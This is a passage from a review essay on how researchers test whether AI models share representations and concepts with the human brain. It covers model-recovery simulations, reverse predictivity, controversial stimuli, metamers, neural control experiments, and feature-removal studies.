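Adding ten more models lowered the maximum to about 70 percent. The winner then had the same type of training objective as the source in only 73.7 percent of simulations, and the same type of architecture in 70.3 percent. These figures include simulations in which the source itself won, so most wrong winners must have differed from the source in both type of objective and type of architecture.

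### Why the wrong model wins

The errors were biased toward certain models. A version of CLIP often ranked first on data that other models had produced. Four of the 20 models ranked below second place on average on their own data.

This bias affects how we should read the results for real people. The same CLIP model predicted human choices most accurately, with 59.6 percent correct, although its lead over several others was not significant. Suppose a model wins on 78 percent of the datasets it generated and on 1 percent of those generated by each of 19 rivals. If all 20 models were equally likely beforehand, a win means there is an 80 percent chance that the model generated the data. If it wins on 5 percent of each rival's datasets, that chance falls to 45 percent.

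Recovery didn't improve when Avitan and Golan reduced every model to 500 features, so differences in the number of fitted weights don't seem to explain the bias. They then looked for properties that predicted how far the source model beat each rival, and found two likely causes.

The first factor is how much the fit to human choices had changed a model's geometry. Models that changed a lot were harder to recover and worse at predicting other models' data. CLIP changed little because its geometry was already close to people's. A model that starts far away has to relearn a large transformation from noisy answers, while a penalty discourages large changes, so another model that starts closer can predict those answers better. Fitting also made the models more alike, because it moved them all towards the same human geometry.

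The second is effective dimensionality after the fit. Models with higher dimensionality were harder to recover, but the evidence for this is weaker. The result disappeared when Avitan and Golan used another measure of dimensionality, while the result for changes in geometry held up. Both analyses rest on only 20 models.

### Accuracy and identifiability

A stricter mapping would change the models less. Avitan and Golan compared four levels of flexibility, from using the features unchanged ("zero-shot") to fitting the full matrix. For each level, the table shows how well the 20 models predicted real human choices and how many weights the mapping has for a model with 1,024 features.

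| Mapping | Weights to fit | Average accuracy | Lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 0 | 43.2% | 36.9–53.7% |
| Diagonal (rescales each feature) | 1,024 | 49.4% | 39.9–55.8% |
| Low-rank (30 output dimensions) | 30,720 | 55.7% | 51.2–59.4% |
| Full | 1,048,576 | 55.5% | 50.7–59.6% |

In the simulations, more flexible mappings made the right model harder to recover. They generally predicted human choices better, but going from 30 dimensions to the full matrix doesn't seem worthwhile, since the two did equally well in the table.

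At each level, Avitan and Golan used the same type of mapping to generate the data and to analyse them. The zero-shot simulations therefore show how well the method works if people's geometry exactly matches that of one of the models, and the low accuracy on real choices suggests that it doesn't. If people's geometry is a stretched version of a model's, a zero-shot comparison could reject the right model, so the simulations don't show that zero-shot comparisons are the best way to find it. The choice of mapping can change the ranking a great deal. One version of SimCLR, a network trained without labels, ranked 17th of 20 with no fitting and 5th with the full matrix.

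Thobani and colleagues argue that prediction and identification don't have to conflict. In their comparison of human visual areas, ridge regression did better than soft matching at both.

Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, used fMRI responses to the same kind of natural images and reached the opposite conclusion. They also compared 35 vision models from known families. For each measure, they divided the difference between the average similarity within families and the average across families by the typical spread of the similarities. This gave 3.95 for RSA, 3.91 for CKA, 3.59 for soft matching, 2.96 for Procrustes and 2.09 for linear regression.

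The disagreement may come partly from the fitting method, since Wu and colleagues used ordinary least squares, without a ridge penalty to limit overfitting. Clear separation is also not always desirable, because two families that have learned the same linearly readable information should score as similar on a measure of that information. Wu and colleagues leave open whether the weak separation reflects such convergence or a limitation of the measure.

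### Simulated brain recordings

Avitan and Golan caution that their figures don't apply to brain data. An odd-one-out trial yields one choice among three, while a scan yields a number for every voxel, with noise that neighbouring voxels may share. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen (2016) argue in *Inferring brain-computational mechanisms with models of activity measurements* that researchers must simulate both how the brain computes and how a scanner or electrode samples its activity. A voxel, for example, averages over many neurons.

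Simpler simulations of fMRI give more encouraging results. In *Representational models*, Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte (2017) generated noisy responses in 160 voxels from known models, including the seven layers of an image network responding to 96 pictures. They then used each analysis method to choose between the true model and one rival. Ordinary regression did no better than chance when the models had nearly as many features as there were stimuli, because such models all make the same predictions. Regression with a ridge-type penalty came within two percentage points of the best possible method.

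However, the simulated responses followed each model's own geometry, and the ridge penalty favours such responses. Avitan and Golan's models had first been transformed to fit human data, which removed much of that advantage. Ridge regression can therefore work well for identifying a model whose geometry the brain shares, but poorly if the brain's geometry is a heavily reweighted version of the model's.

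### A wrong architecture can have the right concepts

The tests recovered the right model far more often than the 5 percent expected by chance, so scores carry information about their source. The failures also matter less for claims about concepts than for claims about mechanisms. ResNet18 and CORnet-S learned to sort the same photographs into the same categories, so someone who mistook one for the other would be wrong about recurrent connections but could still be right that the system distinguishes dogs from chairs.

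A recovery test for concepts would need candidate models that lack the concept. Researchers could generate responses from a network trained only on microscope images of cells, like the one Raugel and colleagues used, and see whether the analysis attributes them to a network that has learned about animals. Neither Han and colleagues nor Avitan and Golan included such a network, so their results can't be used to estimate how often a high score would lead to a false claim about concepts.

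In real studies, the right model is almost certainly not among the candidates. The vision models that Höfling and colleagues tested all fell short of another human brain in how they related to other brain regions. Avitan and Golan therefore call recovery from a closed set necessary but not sufficient. A method that can't find the right model among the candidates deserves little trust when that model is missing, but a method that can find it may still fail when it is missing.

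### What to report before ranking models

Before ranking models, a study should report a recovery test with its own candidate models, stimuli, mapping, amount of data and noise level. The full confusion matrix is more useful than a single percentage because it shows which models tend to rank first on data generated by other models. If the test often confuses two models, the study should report a tie. The computing time is manageable for behavioural data. Avitan and Golan's simulations averaged about 9.5 minutes each, so 600 would take about half a day on their eight graphics processors.

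The study should also repeat the test with the source model removed from the candidates, and check whether the highest-scoring model still shares with the source the property the researchers care about, such as a training objective or a concept. For the real data, it should report scores with and without fitting, and how much the mapping changed each model's geometry.

Error bars should allow for new people and new stimuli. Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, show that the obvious method, which repeatedly resamples both at once, counts measurement noise three times. They correct this by combining three estimates of the variance:

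$$\hat{\sigma}^2 = 2\left(\hat{\sigma}^2_{\text{people}} + \hat{\sigma}^2_{\text{stimuli}}\right) - \hat{\sigma}^2_{\text{both}}$$

The terms on the right of the formula are variance estimates from resampling only people, only stimuli, and both. Suppose people, stimuli and noise each contribute a variance of 1, so the true total is 3. The three estimates are about 2, 2 and 5, and the formula gives 2 × (2 + 2) − 5 = 3. Without the correction, the error bars would be about 29 percent too wide, and a study could miss a real difference between two models.

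## Tests that demand more than a good fit

A ranking that passes a recovery test still reflects only how well models predict the brain on the stimuli in one experiment. The argument's fifth premise also requires that the brain predict the model and that the match hold for new kinds of stimuli. Researchers have tested both requirements. They have also removed features from models and measured how much worse the models performed, which gives some evidence on whether a model uses the information that predicts the brain.

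### Predicting the model from the brain

Suppose a monkey's neurons carry two independent features of a picture, animacy and size, and a network carries both plus the direction of the light. The network predicts the neurons perfectly, but if all three features vary equally, the neurons explain only two thirds of the variance in the network's features. An ordinary brain score would be 100 percent and would not reveal the third feature.

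In *Reverse Predictivity* (2025; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2026), Muzellec and Kar used image networks to predict the responses of neurons in macaque IT cortex, then used the neurons to predict each unit in the networks. According to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), the stimuli included 1,320 images of ten kinds of object, such as bears, chairs and faces, on varied backgrounds. Another 300 images showed the same objects as outlines, drawings and other artistic variations.

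Networks with high scores explained about half the variance in the neurons' responses, yet they often contained units that the neurons could not predict. This could happen because the electrodes recorded only a small sample of IT neurons and missed the ones that resemble those units. To check, Muzellec and Kar predicted one monkey's neurons from another's and found no such asymmetry. If a sample of neurons predicts another monkey's neurons but not a network's unit, that is good evidence that the unit differs from a typical IT neuron. The unit could still have a counterpart in another brain area, or IT could carry the same information in a form that no weighted sum of its neurons' responses recovers.

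The asymmetry counts against the claim that these networks and IT span the same subspace, but it doesn't affect the weaker claim that they share some readable information. It is also compatible with some shared concepts, since a network could have the concept of a dog and also record details of the lighting that IT discards. In *Beyond One-Way Mapping*, Muzellec and Kar (2025) compared the units that neurons predicted best with those they predicted worst. The best-predicted units better predicted how well people and macaques tell objects apart. The part of a network that matches IT therefore seems most relevant to recognising objects as primates do.

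Other networks may share that part too. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* found that, among 162 models, those with more widely shared dimensions predicted IT better (r = 0.74). Many of the shared dimensions captured conceptual properties of objects. This fits the small shared core that Chen and Bonner found, and suggests at least some of that core concerns more than edges and textures.

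### Training a network to be more predictable

Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026), in *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, showed that training can reduce the asymmetry. They trained versions of the label-free network SimCLR and added a penalty that controlled how quickly the variance of one layer's activations falls from the largest direction to the next. They described this fall with an exponent α:

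$$v_i \propto i^{-\alpha}$$

Here $v_i$ is the variance along the i-th largest direction. With α = 1, the tenth direction has a tenth of the variance of the first. With α = 1.5, it has about 3 percent, so the layer concentrates its variance in fewer directions.

The researchers then compared the layer with recordings from 168 sites in macaque IT, which they had not used in training. In the networks with the steepest fall, the variance in the model's units that the neurons explained rose from 12 to 29 percent. To summarise both directions, Kostousov and colleagues used a combined score that penalises a gap between them:

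$$\text{combined score} = \frac{2 R_{\text{forward}} R_{\text{reverse}}}{R_{\text{forward}} + R_{\text{reverse}}}$$

The combined score rose from about 20 to 31 percent. Kostousov and colleagues call the accompanying loss in forward prediction modest, but their figures imply that it was substantial. A reverse score of 12 and a combined score of 20 would require a forward score of 60, while a reverse score of 29 and a combined score of 31 would require one of about 33. The first estimate is rough because the scores are rounded, but even if the combined score were 19, the network's score for predicting the neurons would have fallen from 46 to about 33.

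A network can improve its reverse score by discarding features. In the earlier example, a network that represented only animacy would have a reverse score of 100 percent and a forward score of 50 percent. Effective dimensionality did fall as α rose in these experiments. A high reverse score alone is therefore no better evidence of a match than a high forward score alone, and the two scores are most informative when both are high.

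The match can also depend on what the animal is doing. *Task-Driven Recurrent Demands Reduce ANN Alignment with Primate IT* compared 38 networks with recordings from two monkeys that saw the same 1,320 images in two conditions, passive viewing and a task that required telling objects apart. The study links the demands of the task to a weaker match. Most benchmarks use passive viewing, so their scores may not apply when an animal has to use what it sees.

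### Sentences that share words but not meanings

In ordinary text, sentences about similar things tend to use similar words, so a model can predict a brain's response from the words without representing how they fit together. In *When word order matters*, James Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2025) wrote sentences to separate the effect of the words from the effect of how they are combined. They built 108 sentences in six groups, each group starting from a base sentence such as "the cameraman brought the equipment to the director". Some variations added or replaced words, while others swapped the roles, so that the director might bring the equipment to the cameraman.

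Thirty people read every sentence four times in a high-resolution fMRI scanner. The researchers used RSA to compare how similar the sentences were in brain activity with how similar they were in several models, controlling for differences in sentence length. The simplest model averaged the vectors of a sentence's words and ignored their order. The researchers also took sentence vectors from five transformers and averaged the results. Two other models explicitly represented who did what to whom. AMR-Smatch compares graphs of sentence meaning, and VerbNet-CN keeps a separate vector for each role, such as the person acting or the thing acted on.

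Across all 5,778 sentence pairs, every model correlated positively with the language regions of the brain. Most of those pairs come from different groups and have few words in common, so even the word average is enough to distinguish them. The models differed much more on the 918 pairs within the same group. The table shows the correlations for those pairs and results from an online study in which 502 people rated how similar the sentences were in meaning.

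| Model | Brain activity | People's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Average of word vectors | −0.204 | 0.437 |
| Transformers | −0.045 | 0.639 |
| AMR-Smatch | 0.047 | 0.533 |
| VerbNet-CN | 0.070 | 0.698 |

A negative correlation means that sentence pairs with more similar representations in a model tend to produce less similar brain activity. Sentences with swapped roles were more similar in the transformers' representations than in the brain data or the ratings. Fodor and colleagues conclude that transformers don't combine words and structure into a sentence representation the way the brain does.

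The brain result is hard to interpret because people's own ratings had almost no correlation with brain activity on the same 918 pairs, even though the ratings were highly reliable, at 0.954. Similarity between patterns of brain activity in this experiment therefore did not mainly reflect what readers regard as similarity of meaning. The researchers found that pairs of long sentences produced similar activity in most regions, though their main results held after they controlled for this. Even the best model's correlation of 0.070 accounts for only about 0.5 percent of the variance in the rankings.

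The ratings are better evidence about meaning, and on them the gap between transformers and VerbNet-CN is small. VerbNet-CN also relies on GPT-4, itself a transformer, to identify the roles. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to rate the similarity of each pair, its answers correlated with people's at 0.838, higher than any other method. GPT-4 evidently has the information about who did what to whom and can use it, even though transformer sentence vectors give it too little weight. The study therefore counts against the claim that those vectors and people share a geometry, but it doesn't show that language models lack the concepts. Fodor and colleagues say explicitly that transformers can represent syntax and roles.

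### Images and sentences that expose disagreement

Fodor and colleagues wrote their sentences by hand. Researchers can also use the models to select stimuli, by searching for cases in which two models make opposite predictions. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte introduced these "controversial stimuli" in 2020.

Suppose that, across ordinary photographs, two models' predictions correlate at 0.9 and each model's predictions have mean 0 and variance 1. The average squared difference between their predictions is then 2 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.2. If a search finds an image for which the first model predicts 1 and the second predicts −1, the squared difference for that image is 4. With normally distributed measurement noise, the expected evidence for the right model is proportional to the squared difference, so this image provides about as much expected evidence as 20 ordinary photographs.

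Golan and colleagues synthesised images of handwritten digits and small pictures of objects that different networks classified differently, then asked people what they saw. Networks that had learned how images are distributed predicted people's answers better than networks that had only learned to assign labels, but none fully explained the answers. A 2023 follow-up did the same with sentences, asking people which of two sentences they would be more likely to encounter. GPT-2's choices matched people's best, but every model tested failed on some pairs. Kriegeskorte discusses his continuing work on this approach in the Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models* (2026).

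Model metamers, which Jenelle Feather and others studied in 2023, test a single model instead of a pair. The researchers start with a natural image or sound and synthesise a second one that produces almost the same activations at one stage of the network. People often found the metamers from late stages completely unrecognisable, so a picture of a dog and what looks to us like noise could produce almost the same activations at a late stage.

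This matters for encoding models because no mapping can repair it. If $\varphi(x)$ is the list of activations for a stimulus x, and a metamer x′ has the same activations, then

$$\varphi(x')\,W = \varphi(x)\,W$$

for every possible table of weights W. Any brain region that responds differently to the dog and the noise will therefore prove the model wrong on at least one of them. An ordinary brain score misses the problem because natural test sets contain no metamers. Feather and her co-authors found that a network's standing on conventional brain benchmarks was a poor guide to how recognisable its metamers were.

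The metamers of one network were often unrecognisable to other networks too, which suggests that each had learned its own way of treating different images as the same, beyond what its task required. A concept has to sort new cases as well as familiar ones, so a network that can't distinguish a dog from apparent noise has drawn the boundary around "dog" in a very different place from ours. The network may still share our concepts of the things we meet outside a laboratory, where nobody sees such images, so this failure doesn't undermine a claim limited to natural photographs.

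### Driving neurons with synthetic images

If an encoding model has captured what a neuron responds to, researchers should be able to use it to make the neuron fire. They search for the image x that maximises the predicted response $\varphi(x) \cdot w$, where w holds the fitted weights for that neuron, and show it to the animal. This tests the model on an image that didn't exist when they fitted the weights and that lies well outside the range of ordinary photographs.

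Testing a voxel on images chosen for their high predicted responses can expose a confound that held-out photographs would miss. If a model of an animacy-selective voxel measured only curviness, a search for such images might produce a mass of spirals, and the voxel would respond weakly because spirals aren't alive.

Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo carried out the best-known test in 2019. They used a deep network to synthesise images that pushed many neural sites in monkey V4 above the highest activity that natural images had produced. They also had some success in activating one chosen site while keeping others quiet, even when the sites responded to overlapping parts of the visual field. Tuckute and others extended the idea to language in a 2024 paper. They fitted an encoding model based on GPT-2 to people's brain responses to 1,000 sentences and used it to find new sentences that should produce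 very strong or very weak responses. The sentences had the predicted effects on the language regions of people whose data had not been used in the fitting. Seminar slides from EPFL (2025) describe such results as noninvasive control of neural activity.

These experiments are the strongest evidence for the method. Encoding models did badly when Malhotra and Bowers swapped backgrounds, but here they made correct predictions about stimuli chosen to be extreme. The experiments also test a model more severely than a score does, because the search depends on how the network computes its features from pixels. If J(x) is the table of how each feature changes with each pixel, a small change d to the image changes the predicted response by

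$$w \cdot J(x)\,d$$

Two networks can make nearly the same predictions for every photograph in a test set and still predict that different small changes to a photograph would increase the response.

*Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* compared ResNet-50, a convolutional network, with a version trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to an image. The two had almost identical R squared scores for IT neurons. The researchers used each network to synthesise sets of images meant to raise a neuron's activity in steps, and showed them to the same monkey the next day. The networks differed greatly in how well they controlled the responses. The Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026) reports that leading models also seemed to predict brain activity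 equally well until researchers used them for precise control. Changing the stimuli may therefore be enough to distinguish some dissimilar models that have similar scores, without a new similarity measure.

### Why successful control does not reveal a mechanism

Control depends on the relation between stimulus and response, and very different mechanisms can produce the same relation. Two models whose features differ only by an invertible transformation can make identical predictions for both natural and synthetic images. A search using either model would then find the same images and control the neuron equally well, even if the models' units and geometries differ.

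For example, St-Yves and colleagues trained a branched network whose V4 branch takes no input from its V1 branch. If the V4 branch had learned the right relation between images and responses, researchers could still use it to drive V4.

Researchers can drive neurons even without a model of how they respond. In work described in the Kempner Institute's *Kempner Researchers Harness Generative AI to Reveal What Neurons “Want”*, Wang and Ponce used an image-generating network to search for images that strongly activate neurons, with the neurons' activity guiding the search. A successful search would not show that the image generator works like visual cortex.

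In language, a simple property may explain much of the control. Tuckute and her co-authors found that the strength of the brain's response depended largely on how surprising and how well formed a sentence was, with surprising sentences generally producing stronger responses, up to a point. Lepori and Kay (2026), in *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*, found that surprisal, a measure of how unexpected each word is, explained responses in frontal language regions relatively well even without features from a language model. A much simpler model that estimated surprisal could probably also find sentences that drive those regions. The control experiment also targeted the overall strength of the response, and two sentences about different things can produce equally strong responses.

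Control therefore supports the part of the fifth premise about new stimuli, at least for the regions and properties that researchers have tested. It provides little evidence for or against the claims about geometry, units and causal use. Neuroscientists disagree about what else it shows. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) describes them as divided over whether large models that predict brain responses will help explain how brains work.

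### Training a language model to predict the brain badly

Supporting claims about causal use requires intervening inside the systems. In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, Merlin and Toneva (2026) intervened on three small language models (BERT, GPT-2 and a one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2) to test whether losing the information that predicts brain activity also makes a model worse at language.

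The brain data came from eight people who read a chapter of *Harry Potter* in a scanner and six people who read 11 stories from *The Moth Radio Hour*. Merlin and Toneva attached two outputs to each language model. One continued to predict words, the model's usual task. The other learned to predict the brain scans, but its training signal reached the rest of the model with the sign reversed, so training changed the model's activations to make them less useful for predicting the scans.

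A model could get worse at language simply because this procedure is disruptive, so the researchers trained a comparison model the same way, but with the scans shuffled so that they no longer matched the text. They compared the two models only when the model trained on unshuffled scans predicted the brain significantly worse and the two did not differ significantly at predicting words. With BERT and *Harry Potter*, for example, the models for six of the eight participants met both conditions.

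The tests covered more than 200 datasets on syntax, word meaning, reasoning and other aspects of language. Averaged across the models and both sets of brain data, the models trained to be bad at predicting brain activity scored below the comparison models significantly more often than above them. The difference was significant for BERT and Llama. For GPT-2, it narrowly missed significance on the *Harry Potter* data (p = 0.055) and was inconsistent on the *Moth* data, where the training had removed less of the brain-related information. As a further check, Merlin and Toneva trained models to predict brain activity better. These scored above the comparison models in every setting, but not always above the original models, which had none of this training.

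Merlin and Toneva conclude that a match with the brain is necessary for linguistic competence, but their results support a narrower conclusion. Each of the 200 tests trains a small classifier on the model's activations and measures how well it detects a property, such as a word's part of speech. This shows whether the property can be read out of the activations, but not whether the model uses it. The information that predicts the brain evidently overlaps with information about language. But the models predicted words about as well without the brain-predicting information, at least on text from the same book or stories, so it may not have been essential to the task they originally learned.

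The shuffled comparison also doesn't control for general damage to the activations. Shuffled scans have no real relation to the text, so the reversed signal removes little. Real scans correlate with many properties of the text, including simple ones such as word length. Removing all of these at once could damage the activations broadly, even if none of the lost information was specific to brains. A stronger comparison would remove an equal amount of information that predicts something else about the text, like the random-information check in amnesic probing.

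### Removing the features that predict the brain

A more targeted intervention removes selected features and leaves the others in place. Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis*, using a tool they call Brain-Scope on three models that process video, sound and text together: Ming-flash-omni-2.0, MiniCPM-o 4.5 and Qwen3-Omni. The brain data came from four people who watched the sitcom *Friends*.

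Brain-Scope uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that re-describes a layer's activations as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The list of features was four times as long as the list of activations, with 32 features active for each token. In each model, the researchers picked about 100 features whose activity correlated most with seven large brain networks. They set these features to zero, let the model continue from the altered activations, and compared the damage with the effect of zeroing an equal number of control features.

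| Model | Features removed | Extra loss in brain correlation | Extra loss in accuracy on five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ming-flash-omni-2.0 | 111 | 0.001 | Near zero |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 115 | 0.003 | Near zero |
| Qwen3-Omni | 98 | 0.010 | 1.7 points |

The loss in brain prediction was small relative to these models' correlations with brain activity, which averaged about 0.35 to 0.38 in the study's main analysis. Some loss was also to be expected, because Zhang and colleagues chose the features for their correlation with brain activity and measured the loss with weights fitted before the removal. Fitting a new regression to the remaining features might have recovered the lost accuracy.

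The loss of accuracy in Qwen3-Omni is more interesting because it concerns the model's own answers. On OmniBench, which tests understanding of images and sound together, removing the brain-related features lowered accuracy from 61.3 to 51.7 percent, while removing the control features barely lowered it. But OmniBench had only 571 of the 3,868 questions and accounts for about 52 of the 67 extra errors. On the other four benchmarks, the extra loss averages less than half a percentage point. The control features also carried less activation than the brain-related ones when the researchers removed them, so some of the loss may reflect how much activation they removed rather than which features. Some features that predict brain activity probably do affect Qwen3-Omni's behaviour on at least one task. The near-zero results for the other two models show that features can predict brain activity without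 having a measurable effect on these tasks.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to improve the models with brain data. They labelled questions about *Friends* with the brain network most active during the relevant scene, and trained a separate add-on module on each network's questions. After further training on each benchmark, models with these modules beat models with randomly initialised ones in 14 of 15 comparisons, by 3.3 percentage points on average. The randomly initialised modules had not been trained on *Friends*, so the advantage could come from extra training in answering questions about video and sound. To test this, Zhang and colleagues propose grouping the questions in a way unrelated to the brain.

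Removing features from a regression is a different test, because it does not change the network's own computation. *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity* identified units in image networks that respond selectively to one category, such as faces, bodies or places. It then fitted encoding models for brain regions with the same preferences, once without those units and once with only those units. The units were neither necessary nor sufficient for predicting the regions' responses. A good score in a region that responds to faces is therefore poor evidence that the network has face units like those of the brain, since the regression can predict the region's responses from other units.

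None of these interventions acted directly on a brain. Control experiments change brain activity only through the stimulus, which alters many signals at once, so they can't isolate the one a person or monkey relies on. To test the claim of shared causal use, researchers would have to disrupt matching signals in both systems. For example, they could temporarily silence a small part of a monkey's IT cortex while it sorts pictures of animals and tools, remove the network features that best predict that part, and compare the mistakes. If the monkey began to confuse dogs with chairs while the network confused dogs with wolves, the two would be using the signal differently, even if one predicted the other well.

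## What may be said of human-like AI representations

Without experiments that disrupt matching signals in a brain and a model, claims that the two work alike rest on indirect evidence, much of it from encoding models. *Unifying the structures of language in a neural population code* (Nastase, Zada and colleagues, 2026) makes such a claim about language.

### Nastase and Murphy on mechanisms of language

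A large language model represents each word in its context as a long list of numbers, called an embedding. It learns by predicting the next word, and has none of the symbolic rules built in that many linguists use to describe how words combine into phrases. The same embedding space represents both grammar and meaning. Nastase and colleagues argue that the brain does something similar, because it represents information in large populations of neurons, each of which responds to a mixture of features.

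They say that a good linear fit means the language model captures some features of the stimulus that brain activity also encodes, but does not by itself establish a similar architecture or algorithm. They also list large differences between the two systems. A person would need thousands of years to read the training text of a recent GPT model, and a transformer has exact access to thousands of earlier words, which a listener does not. They say they defend a "narrower" claim, that both systems have converged on a similar representational format, a distributed code with many dimensions.

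That claim is plausible, but we can learn very little about concepts from it, because almost any artificial neural network has a distributed code with many dimensions, including the one that Raugel and colleagues trained on microscope images of cells. Two systems can both have such a code without sharing concepts, just as English and Finnish share an alphabet but someone who reads only English can't read Finnish.

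In places the article makes stronger claims. It cites a study in which a linear mapping from embeddings predicted brain activity for words left out of the fitting, and says this suggests that the geometries of the embeddings and the brain activity are "remarkably well-aligned". This doesn't follow, because a linear mapping can stretch the embedding space and so change its geometry. The article's conclusion also describes the language model as a "fully mechanistic model" that processes natural language.

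Murphy (2026), in *No country for old linguists*, objects to this last step. He accepts that comparing language models with brains is valuable and that the results can constrain hypotheses about mechanisms, but he denies that they can identify a mechanism on their own. He also finds the article's caveat hard to reconcile with its conclusion. He calls the problem logical, causal and computational underdetermination. Evidence underdetermines a theory when it fits the theory's rivals equally well.

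Each of the three problems has a counterpart in encoding research. The logical problem is that a model can predict the brain without having its mechanism, even though a model with that mechanism should predict the brain. Olivia Guest and Andrea Martin made this argument about neural networks in 2023. The causal problem is that a signal can predict brain activity without affecting what either system does. The computational problem is that different computations can produce the same results. For example, two calculators can produce the same sums although one adds digit by digit and the other looks up the answers in a table, and an encoding model that used only their answers couldn't distinguish them.

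Part of the dispute comes from the word "mechanistic". In *Open reviews* (2026), Nastase writes that embeddings play a "mechanistic role" in an explicit model that processes and produces language. This is true of the language model itself, since researchers can trace every calculation from an embedding to the next word. A mechanistic model of the brain would also need parts that correspond to parts of the brain and perform the same functions. The phrase in the article's conclusion fits the first sense, while Murphy objects to the second.

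The remaining disagreement is over the third premise, applied to mechanisms instead of concepts, which is that a system that worked differently would have predicted the brain less well. Nastase and colleagues cite evidence for this. In about 100 hours of recorded conversation, embeddings from the speech-recognition model Whisper predicted brain activity far better than phonemes or parts of speech did. Shuffled data splits, which Hadidi and colleagues criticised, are unlikely to explain results like this. Nastase's list in *Open reviews* (2025) shows that several leading groups, including the one behind the Whisper study, already held out contiguous stretches of data.

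But part-of-speech labels aren't a rival mechanism. A program that worked out the structure of each sentence by rules would pass through many intermediate states that the labels leave out. The labels also give the regression a few dozen numbers, while embeddings give it hundreds or thousands. A fairer test would take its features from a rule-based system that can handle ordinary conversation. Nastase and colleagues reply, in effect, that nobody has managed to build one. That is a good reason to treat language models as the best available candidate, though they may still be the wrong one.

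Nastase and colleagues themselves warn that researchers can recover something like a grammatical tree from a language model's internal activity even if the tree doesn't drive the model's computations. By the same reasoning, researchers can predict brain activity from embeddings even if the brain doesn't compute the way the model does.

In *Formal Properties of Language as Constraints on Neural Dynamics* (2026), Murphy proposed another way to choose between mechanisms. He requires any candidate mechanism to preserve several formal properties, including how words are grouped, which determines whether "old" in "old men and women" applies to everyone or only to the men. In his simulations, the grouping could be decoded most accurately from combination rules that his requirements exclude. If his requirements are right, choosing the mechanism with the best decoding accuracy would mean choosing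 a wrong one. Nastase and colleagues would probably not accept the requirements, because these come from the kind of formal theory they want to replace.

*Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) distinguishes how-possibly explanations, which show how something could happen, from how-actually explanations, which identify the mechanism that makes it happen. Language models are strong evidence that a system can learn fluent language from text without built-in grammatical rules, which some linguists had thought impossible. Whether children learn this way is a how-actually question, and a brain score helps much less in answering it. Resnik (2026), in *Are Language Models Models?*, is more sceptical. He considers language models good tools but thinks calling them cognitive models overstates the case, whether one compares their physical workings, their algorithms or the problem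 they solve.

### Object concepts inferred from a model's choices

Some claims about human-like concepts rely mainly on behaviour. A prominent example is *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (Du et al., *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025). Du and colleagues gave language models, including some that also process images, the odd-one-out task that Muttenthaler and colleagues had used, and collected 4.7 million answers about 1,854 everyday objects. They then fitted 66 numbers to each object so that objects the model tended to keep together had similar numbers.

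The resulting dimensions were mostly interpretable, and the objects clustered much as they do in people's judgments. Du and colleagues also found a match with activity in brain areas that respond to bodies, faces and places. They concluded that the models' object representations share fundamental similarities with people's but are not identical to them.

Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted their matrix to human choices, but Du and colleagues fitted each model's 66 dimensions to that model's own answers. The resemblance between the models' behaviour and people's therefore can't come from a mapping fitted to human data. This is an advantage over an encoding score.

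The 66 numbers summarise a model's answers, not its internal activations. A model could organise objects quite differently inside and still give the conventional answer. Everyday objects are also so varied that the task rarely tests fine distinctions. If the 1,854 objects fell into 20 equal categories and the experimenters drew triplets at random, only about one triplet in 400 would contain three objects of the same kind, such as three musical instruments.

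The behavioural evidence supports something close to the claim of shared geometry, one of the six listed, but the geometry is of judgments, not activations. It doesn't support the claim about concepts, because we can know that a model groups a kettle with a teapot without knowing whether it expects both to be hot after use.

*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) found that when language models inferred a concept from examples in their input, their representations converged on a shared structure that predicted human judgments and matched brain activity. It concludes that "critical aspects" of human concepts can be learned from language alone. The claim is limited to "aspects", and a match can be good in one respect and poor in another. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023) compared human ratings of 4,442 words with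 those of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Both models were close to people in areas such as emotion but lagged in what things feel like and how people handle them. GPT-4 had already narrowed this gap, and both models are now old, but a single overall score would have hidden the gap.

### Foundation models and model organisms

Other researchers are training AI models directly on brain recordings. According to The Transmitter, Meta, Stanford University, Neuralink and others have released or begun building foundation models of human or mouse brains this year, and several teams are betting tens of millions of dollars that such models will keep improving with more data. In November 2026, the neuroscientists Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault debated in *The Journal of Neuroscience* whether models that predict brain activity will also help explain how the brain works, and whether such an explanation requires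 a model of the body too.

A network trained on brain recordings can't show that AI comes to resemble the brain on its own, because its ability to predict more recordings shows only that the training worked. Evidence for convergence has to come from a network that never had access to brain data, such as an ordinary language model.

*Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* (Toneva, 2026) suggests treating AI models as neuroscientists treat mice or fruit flies. Researchers who study mice first have to find out how the animal works and then which findings carry over to people, because nobody designed mice to test theories of memory. The same is true of AI models, because their internal workings emerged in training. The proposal is especially attractive for language because, as Toneva noted in the talk *Improving Large Language Models as Model Organisms of Language* (2026), no other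 animal has a clear counterpart to it.

In one example from Toneva's group, language models trained only on text could predict activity in the auditory cortex, which tracks the sounds of speech. The group suspected that word length was responsible, because words with more letters usually have more sounds. When they disrupted the model's information about word length, it could no longer predict this activity. This test is much better evidence of why the model's predictions had worked than the prediction score alone. But Toneva points out that the group spotted the problem only because scientists already understand the auditory cortex fairly well, and that similar correlations could mislead researchers studying less familiar regions.

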